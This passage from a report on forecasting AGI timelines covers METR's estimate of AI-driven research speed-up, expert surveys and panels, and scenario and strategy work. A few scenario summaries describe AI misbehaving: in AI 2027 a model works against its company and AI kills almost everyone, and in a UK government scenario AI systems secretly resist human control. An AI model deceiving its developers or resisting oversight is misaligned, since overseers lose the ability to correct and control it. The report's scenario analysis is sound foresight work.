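Engineers can't reliably judge how much AI tools speed up their work. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools are much better now, but the trial is a reason to prefer outside measurement to engineers' own estimates.

In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

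They responded by keeping only the model's simulated histories that matched METR's figure. Those gave a median date of February 2027 for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human team without AI. Also requiring the histories to match a slower 1.2-fold speed-up in May pushed the date later. Simpler extrapolations, including one based on Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks it has automated, mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. All the contributors now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress.

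Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but when a model gave what happened a probability of less than 4%, the remaining runs are a small and unusual sample, and some part of the model may be wrong. The authors say this too and offer several possible explanations without settling on one. The simpler extrapolations provide only modest support, since several of them use the same METR estimate or Anthropic's reports about itself.

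Outsiders can't check the number that changed the forecast most. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR also says that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, found the public part striking. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she concludes that Anthropic has probably already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the value of *r* in the simplified version of Davidson's model, which can't be determined from a single measurement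 of the current speed.

### Which signals deserve weight

Sarma and colleagues rank six signals about the timing of advanced AI by how robust they are. They call a signal robust if it is consistent and its sources are independent of each other. A high rating doesn't mean the signal predicts a particular year well.

| Signal | Robustness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | High | More compute doesn't guarantee more capability |
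| Capital investment | High | Markets can overshoot or undershoot |
| Forecast dates moving earlier | High | Definitions differ, and the forecasters aren't a representative group |
| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | New methods or new measures could break the pattern |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes to inputs move them a lot |
| Effects on the economy | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

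Compute and investment rank high because they are countable physical or financial quantities. Large technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, and they lose money if they're wrong. But the firms that invest the most also tend to make the boldest predictions, and a company may spend heavily just to avoid falling behind a rival.

Scaling laws relate a model's compute to its error at predicting text. Error falls as a power of compute, so each doubling of compute cuts error by about the same fraction. With an exponent of 0.05, close to an early estimate, that fraction is about 3%. The pattern has held over many factors of ten in compute, but a model with lower prediction error can't necessarily run a research project, which is why the rating is in the middle.

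The low rating for specific dates looks right. Kokotajlo's expected date for the most important milestones went from about 2027 to about 2030 during 2025, and by November 2026 it was back in 2027.

The high rating for forecast dates moving earlier is more generous. Sarma and colleagues rate it as strong partly because surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved in the same direction. But they also note that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Many of these people also look at the same METR chart, so their agreement counts for less than if each had found separate evidence.

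## Asking experts: surveys and forecasting panels

Some inputs to the models in the previous section, such as the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, came from one person's judgement. Survey researchers put questions like that to hundreds or thousands of people. The answers show how widely informed opinion varies, but they depend a lot on who replies and how the researchers word the questions.

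### How researchers run a survey

Researchers start with a sampling frame, the list of people they might invite. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports a survey that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Their frame was people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Murphy and colleagues, who set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so their frame covers computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and researchers at think tanks.

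Most people invited to take part in surveys and panels don't reply. Grace and colleagues got answers from 15% of those they contacted, and only about 7% of the people in LEAP's full sampling frame took part. If people with strong views about AI are more likely to answer, the results will be skewed towards those views. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of their respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of the people they invited. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers so that the sample roughly matched the invitation list on these and several other traits, and their headline results barely changed. But weighting can't correct for a trait that nobody recorded, such as being more excited about AI than colleagues of the same age and employer.

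A single date would not show how uncertain a person is, so researchers ask for several estimates. Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take for an event to become that likely. They gave the other half three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and asked how likely the event was by then. LEAP's organisers often ask for a low, a middle and a high estimate of a quantity, with a 25% chance that the true value is below the low estimate and a 25% chance that it is above the high one.

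The researchers then have to pool the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves:

*F*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *Fᵢ*(*t*)

Here *Fᵢ*(*t*) is person *i*'s probability that the event happens by year *t*, and the headline date is the year in which the averaged curve *F* reaches 50%. LEAP's organisers usually report the median of the experts' own middle estimates instead. The two methods can give different dates. If three people put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%, 50% and 1%, the median person's date is 2040, but the averaged curve has reached only 37% by then, so its date is later.

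Many surveys also collect written reasons. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract the main arguments from respondents' explanations, then checked and adjusted the list by hand. A second model tagged each appearance of those arguments. The resulting counts show which arguments people mention most, but not how much any argument moved a forecast.

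### Tasks, occupations and a 69-year gap

Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers so far, with 2,778 respondents in October 2023. Its best-known question was about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled forecast gave a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Another group of respondents forecast the full automation of labour, meaning machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and gave it a 50% chance by 2116.

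The two dates should be close together. A job consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every job. Economic deployment, the explanation that Sarma and colleagues offer, can't account for the gap, because both definitions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, which also exceeded 60 years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. The order of the questions may contribute. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last. That probably brought the hardest cases to mind. Another possible cause is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major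 disruption. The fitted curves may also contribute, because half the respondents usually gave no probability for anything more than 50 years away, so a date 93 years away depends partly on the shape of the curve beyond their answers.

Respondents gave different dates for the same milestone depending on how the question was asked. Those asked to name the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a given chance of arriving put even odds at 2040, 17 years away, while those asked for its chance of arriving by a given year put even odds at 2057, 34 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The date is therefore much less certain than the change in opinion, for which the 13-year move is still good evidence because the wording was the same both times and researchers from the two conferences covered in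 2022 gave much the same answers as the larger 2023 sample.

Respondents also gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad long-run outcome from such machines, for example human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of them put the chance of an outcome that bad at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded.

By January 2026 AI Impacts had published a reanalysis of the 2023 data and answers to questions about its methods, but no new survey. Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 results as the latest from a large expert survey. The 2047 date therefore reflects what researchers thought before reasoning models arrived, and is about three years out of date as a measure of current expert opinion.

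### A panel that answers every month

LEAP deals with this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. It began in June 2025 with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments (mostly on geopolitical questions), and about 1,400 members of the public. Murphy and colleagues planned to run the surveys for at least three years, with five or six questions in each, and to start repeating questions in the second year.

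The organisers pay experts about $167 per survey and award prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. Accuracy prizes are a good incentive on questions that resolve soon, but a weak one on a question about 2050. In the first three waves the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, or about eight minutes a question, while the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% after the first wave and by another 4% after the second.

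Murphy and colleagues arrived at their roughly even split between uncertainty and disagreement by dividing the spread of the forecasts on each question into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts' central forecasts

The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030. A quarter of the experts said 9% or less, and a quarter said 30% or more. Experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts accounted for 53% of the total variance. The organisers showed respondents a 2024 baseline of 2%, but the study behind that figure later produced a range with a midpoint of about 4%, so anyone who reasoned forwards from the baseline started too low.

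### Wave 8: AGI by 2050, on one condition

The panel's most detailed forecasts of AGI come from its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
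- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the same article describes a harder target, beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Both targets exclude physical work, which makes them easier to reach than Grace and colleagues' high-level machine intelligence.

Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. The median expert said 80%. Panellists then forecast the year, assuming that this would happen. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

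The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. With that chance included, the probability of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall probability reaches 50% when the probability conditional on agreement reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% that experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, so the date with even odds is around 2057. This figure is rough, since the medians come from different people, but it better matches what most readers mean when they ask when experts expect AGI.

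Because the AGI question was new, the evidence of a shift since 2025 comes from a repeated question about AI's impact by 2040, which uses a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of these experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%. The shift is modest for nine months of rapid AI progress, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast.

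AI progress overtook some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts. The median expert expected the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert also gave even odds of an eight-hour 80% horizon by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same odds by 2028. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long as 50% horizons, the 50% horizon of a working week that METR reported for GPT-6 Astra in November 2026 implies that AI has already reached an 80% horizon of about eight hours.

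### Slow and rapid worlds

Wave 4, in late 2025, produced a similar result for a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. One reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, so a few lucky runs could have changed the score a lot. In the same wave, the median expert expected the total capacity of very large data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 in 2030, within the International Energy Agency's range of 62 to 108.

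Wave 9 of the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, in May and June 2026, covered harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. The survey also asked when the US, UK or EU would first restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave even odds that this would happen by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because both models were already out. The resolution criteria were clear, but many officials would probably care more about the suspension than about whether the models had already been released.

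The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes Wave 10, which turned to benefits in June and July 2026. Both waves used conditional forecasts to compare a world where AI is only a capable assistant in 2030 with one where it matches or surpasses the best people at most work.

| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
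|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

The experts therefore expect rapid progress to bring more danger and better health, but not to make people much happier. Average life satisfaction worldwide is about 5.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, however fast AI advanced.

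### A vote share reported as a probability

In the November 2025 launch paper for LEAP, Murphy and colleagues misreported one of their most striking results. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The organisers had actually asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The 23% was the average share predicted to choose "rapid", which is different from the probability that progress will be rapid.

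The size of the difference depends on how the panel would vote in each case. Let *p* be an expert's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" if progress had been rapid, and *b* the share who would choose it anyway. The vote share that the expert should predict is

*s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

An expert who gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects *a* to be 90% and *b* to be 15%, should answer 22.5%. That is almost exactly the published figure, even though this expert's probability of rapid progress is less than half the published probability.

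A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found the problem after checking the exact wording of the question. The reader first complained that even the "slow" scenario included a lot of progress, such as AI handling about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and that respondents had no option below it. A co-author replied that "slow" also covered anything slower, and agreed to make clear that a chosen scenario was only the best match of the three. The reader then noticed that the answers weren't probabilities, but couldn't persuade the institute. A second critic worked through the mathematics with the institute's staff, and by early December they had corrected the paper and the online announcement, though copies with the old wording still circulate. According to the new text, the average expert thinks that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid".

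The institute sensibly asked about votes because no official statistic measures whether AI progress was "rapid", and a later vote gives the organisers something to score. They also pointed out, fairly, that their main findings rested on many other questions, since this was one of 18. But the correction couldn't fix the data, because at least one superforecaster admitted to answering with a probability and nobody knows how many others did. This was also the question closest to what most readers wanted to know. Wave 8's AGI question still relies on the panel's verdict, but forecasters now give the probability that a majority will agree, which is much harder to misreport.

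### What economists disagree about

Two economists can forecast different growth because they expect AI to develop differently, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Karger and colleagues designed their 2026 study to separate these two causes. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group invited for being well known, such as Nobel prize winners.

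Respondents first gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, again as an expert panel would judge it. The economists' averages were 39%, 47% and 14%. Respondents then forecast the economy overall and under each scenario. The median economist expected US growth of 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s, slightly above the recent rate of 2.4%. Under rapid progress, the forecasts rose to 3.3% for the late 2020s and 3.5% for the late 2040s. AI professionals expected 5.3% in the late 2040s if progress was rapid.

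The economists' forecasts for work changed more. About 62% of American adults now have a job or are looking for one. The median economist expected this share to fall to 55% by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI, and most of the rest to an ageing population and other trends that would happen anyway.

Karger and colleagues found that most of the variation in these forecasts came from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. A rough calculation with the growth figures shows why. The middle half of the economists gave rapid progress a probability between about 7% and 20%. Moving from one end of that range to the other adds only about 0.1 percentage points to expected growth in the late 2020s. But when the economists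 all assumed rapid progress, their combined growth forecasts for the same years still ranged from 1.2% to 6.4% (the 10th to the 90th percentile).

In their written reasons, economists most often argued that the economy would take a long time to absorb AI, as it had with electricity, cars and personal computers. If they are right, better forecasts of AI capabilities won't settle much of the argument about growth. Evidence on how quickly companies reorganise around AI would be more useful.

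However, the result depends on how precisely the scenarios define AI progress. "Rapid" covers everything from AI that narrowly beats most professionals to AI far beyond human ability. If two economists imagine different systems under that label, their disagreement about AI would look like a disagreement about economics.

### What surveys can and can't show

Surveys are good at showing how much informed opinion varies. LEAP's data alone show that there is no expert consensus that AGI is imminent, or that it is a century away. They also show that professional background explains little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, which is surprising given economists' reputation for scepticism about AI.

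The centre of the spread is less reliable because it depends on who answers. In a 2025 online survey by the AI Digest, the median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That is 17 years earlier than the AI researchers' date. Some of the difference arises because the AI Digest survey was later and excluded physical tasks. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview", and people who share that view were probably keener to take it.

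Grace and colleagues have some evidence against a strong bias of this kind in their survey. They paid respondents, revealed little about the topic in the invitation, and found that only 7.6% had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Enthusiasts are therefore less likely to have dominated the sample, but most of these experts were answering a question they hadn't thought much about. The group also found, in all three of its surveys, that researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America.

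Framing can have an even larger effect when the probabilities are small. Grace and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. Those who saw the odds of other rare events gave estimates almost a million times lower than those who didn't. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers, but measuring it requires a survey that words the question in more than one way.

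A survey also can't show who is right. Averaging many forecasts cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that most forecasters share, such as expecting AI to improve more slowly than it does. People who know a lot about AI also aren't necessarily good at forecasting it. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so officials have little reason so far to prefer one group's date for AGI to the other's.

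## Scenarios and strategic analysis

To act on a forecast of when AGI will arrive, even a well-calibrated one, an official also needs to know what would lead to AGI, what the companies and governments involved would want at each step, which options would be open, and which early signs would justify a change of plan. Scenario writers and strategic analysts try to work these out.

A scenario can include reasoning that a probability leaves out. For example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance that Chinese spies will steal a leading American AI model next year. *AI 2027* describes the choice the spies would face. They expect only one opportunity, because the American company will tighten its security once it detects a theft. They can take the current model, which would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%, or wait for a better one that they may be unable to steal. An official who follows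 this reasoning can see that the company needs strong security before its models become useful for AI research.

### AI 2027: one future in detail

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked out the content of *AI 2027*, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. They wrote the story forwards, one period at a time, until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. The supporting research, including the timelines model, was written alongside the story, so the plot isn't simply that model's output.

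In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each of its models to help build the next. By early 2026 AI has made the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster, and by January 2027 three times as fast. During 2027 its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at every task. AI 2027 presents this as roughly a median guess, but says the change could plausibly happen five times faster or slower. A government might therefore have as little as ten weeks or as long as five years to respond, and would need very different plans for each.

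The story has two endings, which diverge when OpenBrain finds signs that its best model is working against it. In one, the company keeps using the model, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, it returns to a design that humans can monitor more easily and keeps control, although a small committee ends up with enormous power. The writers said they were aiming for accuracy and weren't recommending either path. The story is most useful for deciding which problems inside AI companies to prepare for, such as theft or a deceptive model, but it is a poor guide to when those problems will happen.

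The same team at the AI Futures Project later wrote *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario that does make a recommendation. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the aim as about a decade of slower, more transparent development, with time to make AI systems safe and to stop a few people from gaining too much power.

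### Government scenario sets

Governments tend to prefer several contrasting scenarios to a single one. For its first set of scenarios, in 2023, the UK's Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts and chose five factors that were important and very uncertain. Each factor had two extreme outcomes, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Analysts removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

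The new set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), uses six factors, each scored from 1 to 5. That allows 15,625 combinations, so the choice of five scenarios depends heavily on judgement.

| Scenario for 2030 | Capability | Open access and competition | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
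| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A capability score of 1 still means better AI than in 2026. Slow Burn and Open Frontier share that score but differ on almost everything else. In Open Frontier, freely available models are nearly as good as the best closed ones, so more businesses can afford AI and more criminals can misuse it. Officials therefore still need to prepare for cyberattacks even if AI progress has slowed.

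The scenarios leave out any action by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies against them. A department can stress test a plan by asking where it fails in each future, or backcast by choosing a future it wants and working out the steps that would lead there. One gap in the set is that users never have to plan for very capable AI that behaves well, because AI systems secretly resist human control in the only future with the highest capability score.

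*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), covers only AI capabilities. They used expert interviews, a literature review and trend extrapolation to describe four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They concluded that the evidence couldn't rule out any of them, and assigned no probabilities. They therefore advise governments to consider the whole range, from roughly the AI of 2025 to systems that broadly surpass humans.

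The bottom of that range has already risen, at least for software. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, and in their "stalls" scenario, AI can still only do tasks that take people hours. METR's latest 50% time horizon is longer than that, at a working week. In the "continues" scenario, AI can do many month-long professional tasks in 2030. If METR's recent trend holds, software horizons will reach a month by mid-2027 at a 50% success rate and by early 2028 at 80%. Social skills and robotics, which the OECD set also covers, may take longer. Even so, a department using these scenarios should check which are still possible.

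### Forethought's case for preparing early

A strategic paper usually starts from a premise and works out what people should do if it is true. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) starts from the premise that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress within a decade. It asks readers to imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast, while officials and legislatures still think and negotiate at the usual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and the 23 years between the bombing of Hiroshima and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would have shrunk to a little over two.

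MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this could happen without AI improving itself in a feedback loop, and even if growth in compute stopped soon. They reason that once AI can substitute for human researchers, total research effort can grow much faster than the human workforce ever has. For example, a workforce that grows 4% a year is about 1.5 times larger after a decade, while one that doubles every year is about 1,000 times larger. The argument is weakest in the step from research effort to technology, because experiments, factories and clinical trials can't all speed up a thousandfold.

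MacAskill and Moorhouse then list "grand challenges" that such a decade would bring, including new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, a race to claim resources in space, and digital beings that might deserve moral consideration. Many of these could wait if well-behaved superintelligent AI could soon solve them better than people can. The paper gives four reasons not to wait: the problem arrives before that AI does, the chance to act closes early, early choices set precedents, or the solution takes a long time to put in place. For example, someone could use AI-run security forces to carry out a coup before anyone had a superintelligent adviser to consult.

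This gives funders and governments a way to choose what to work on now. The paper's main conclusion is that preparing for AGI involves more than making AI safe. But the urgency comes mostly from the premise that technology will speed up a lot. If it speeds up only a little, governments will have decades to deal with most of the list, and early work on space law would take money from more immediate problems.

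### Three cruxes

Sarma and colleagues trace most of the disagreement about AI's future to three cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's conclusions.

People disagree about whether present methods are enough to reach AGI. Those who think so point to the scaling laws, which have held so far. Sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan. Some add that these models can't invent the methods that would replace them. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research is some evidence against this last claim, though AI could speed up research without inventing new methods. Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from training runs costing $10 billion or more, and from whether the resulting models can handle problems unlike any in their training.

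Another crux is how fast AI will spread through the economy. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants did more and better work with GPT-4 on tasks it was good at, and worse work on tasks it wasn't. Humlum and Vestergaard found very little effect on the Danish labour market through early 2024. Neither result settles much. Those who expect fast adoption and those who expect slow adoption would both predict few visible gains at this stage, given how long electrification took to raise productivity.

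The third is the speed of takeoff, where researchers use "slow" to mean different things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if the move from human-level AI to superintelligence takes decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls it slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, about eight times the recent US rate, which would still be too fast for most government plans. Other researchers expect shortages of hardware, data or new ideas to hold AI back for a decade or more after it can do all of AI research.

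Sarma and colleagues combine the answers into four typical positions:

| Position | Present methods | Spread and takeoff | Expected timing | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Enough, with small improvements | Both fast | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s | Invest urgently in safety and prepare for rapid change |
| Moderate paradigm-shift advocate | Need some new ideas | Spread uncertain, takeoff gradual | AGI from the mid-2030s to the 2040s | Build capacity steadily and watch key indicators |
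| Sceptical paradigm-shift advocate | Fundamentally limited | Too early to ask about takeoff | AGI in the 2050s or later | Govern today's AI and avoid overpreparing |
| Economic sceptic | May be enough | Slow spread, whatever happens in the labs | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later | Respond to job losses as they appear |

A scaling maximalist and an economic sceptic can agree on when AGI will arrive and still give opposite advice. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* shows how much can depend on the second crux. It argues that US national security circles are wrong to see competition with China as a sprint to AGI, and calls for a national strategy to spread AI through the economy. This is good advice if economic strength comes from using AI widely, but it is riskier if the first company to automate AI research gains a lead that others can't close.

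### The case for slow change

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument for slow change. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to have large effects, but over decades.

They distinguish progress in AI methods from building products, persuading people to use them and reorganising jobs around them. AI companies can speed up the methods, but much of the rest depends on other people. A hospital that wants AI to read scans has to test it on its own patients, decide who is liable for mistakes, retrain staff and change its routines. A model that is right 95% of the time may still be too unreliable if its errors include missed cancers. A better model removes some of these obstacles, but hospital boards and courts won't make decisions much faster because of it.

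Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence automatically gives AI power over people. Organisations decide how much authority to give an AI system, and a business has good reasons not to rely on one it can't control. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, for example through better cyber defences, than limit who can build powerful models. Such limits could leave a few companies in control of AI, and a failure at any one of them would do more damage.

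This is a strong case for most of the economy, and it fits the economists' forecasts in the previous section. It is weakest for AI research itself. An AI company can start using a new model on the day it finishes training, because its staff are experts, its work is digital and it has no outside regulator to satisfy. Slow adoption in hospitals therefore doesn't rule out rapid progress inside the labs, and METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests such progress has begun. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that experiments need scarce chips and that useful products need feedback from the real world.

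Their view is probably the better guide for a hospital regulator, but an office that tests new models for dangerous abilities can't rely on it. Departments that use only the UK scenarios may never consider this view properly, because none of the five scenarios combines high capability with low adoption, though the Government Office for Science acknowledges that this combination is possible.

### Choosing without agreed odds

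Planners speak of deep uncertainty when people can't agree on the probabilities, or even on a full list of what might happen. One response is to look for options that do reasonably well in every future. *AI Preparedness*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is an example. CFG began with more than 40 policies for Europe. Its evaluators rated each one for urgency, political prospects, difficulty and performance in five futures, and also picked their ten favourites. CFG kept 20. It flagged a policy as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw a serious downside in a particular future.

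One of the 20 policies is a unified European capital market, which would help AI companies raise money. CFG considers it critical if a few giant companies dominate AI or if the US and China race each other, and useful but less urgent if progress levels off. CFG also rates the policy's political prospects as low, and warns that the 20 policies depend on one another, so carrying out only some could undermine the rest. European politics could therefore cause the package to fail even if it suits any future for AI.

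Many people argue for early preparation because they think too little would do more harm than too much. Sarma and colleagues accept this argument for the capacity to test AI systems, but they warn that it can be used to justify almost any spending. Overreacting does real harm that is hard to see, such as when start-ups can't afford to comply with new rules or when nobody attempts certain research.

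### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. A government can wait, build the capacity to test AI systems, or restrict large models now. AI progress may turn out to be slow, steady or rapid. Each cell shows the payoff, in arbitrary units of benefit to the country, followed by the regret in brackets. Regret is the gap between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in that future.

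| Option | Slow (70%) | Steady (25%) | Rapid (5%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 (0) | 6 (2) | −30 (35) | 7.0 | 35 |
| Build capacity | 7 (3) | 8 (0) | −10 (15) | 6.4 | 15 |
| Restrict now | −8 (18) | 2 (6) | 5 (0) | −4.9 | 18 |

An option's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 − 0.05 × 30 = 7.0, the highest of the three options. Under the minimax regret rule, which does not use probabilities, the best option is building capacity because it has the smallest worst-case regret.

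The option with the highest expected value depends on the chance of rapid progress, which nobody knows well. If that chance rises from 5% to 8% and the chance of slow progress falls by the same amount, building capacity becomes the best option, and it remains so until the chance of rapid progress passes 42%. Forecasters are unlikely to settle whether the chance is 5% or 8%, but many of them could agree that it is between 8% and 42%.

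Minimax regret has its own weaknesses. If an analyst decides that restrictions would work better than expected in the rapid future and raises that payoff from 5 to 10, the largest regret from building capacity rises to 20. The rule then switches to restricting now, even though the payoffs from building capacity haven't changed. The rule also ignores probabilities, so a future with a 5% probability has as much influence as one with a 70% probability. Regret is useful for finding the future in which a plan does worst, but a better reason to choose an option is usually that it stays best over a wide range of probabilities.

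### Plans that can change

A government can follow an adaptive plan instead of making one permanent choice. It takes a first step now and decides in advance which observable signs, called triggers, would make it reconsider.

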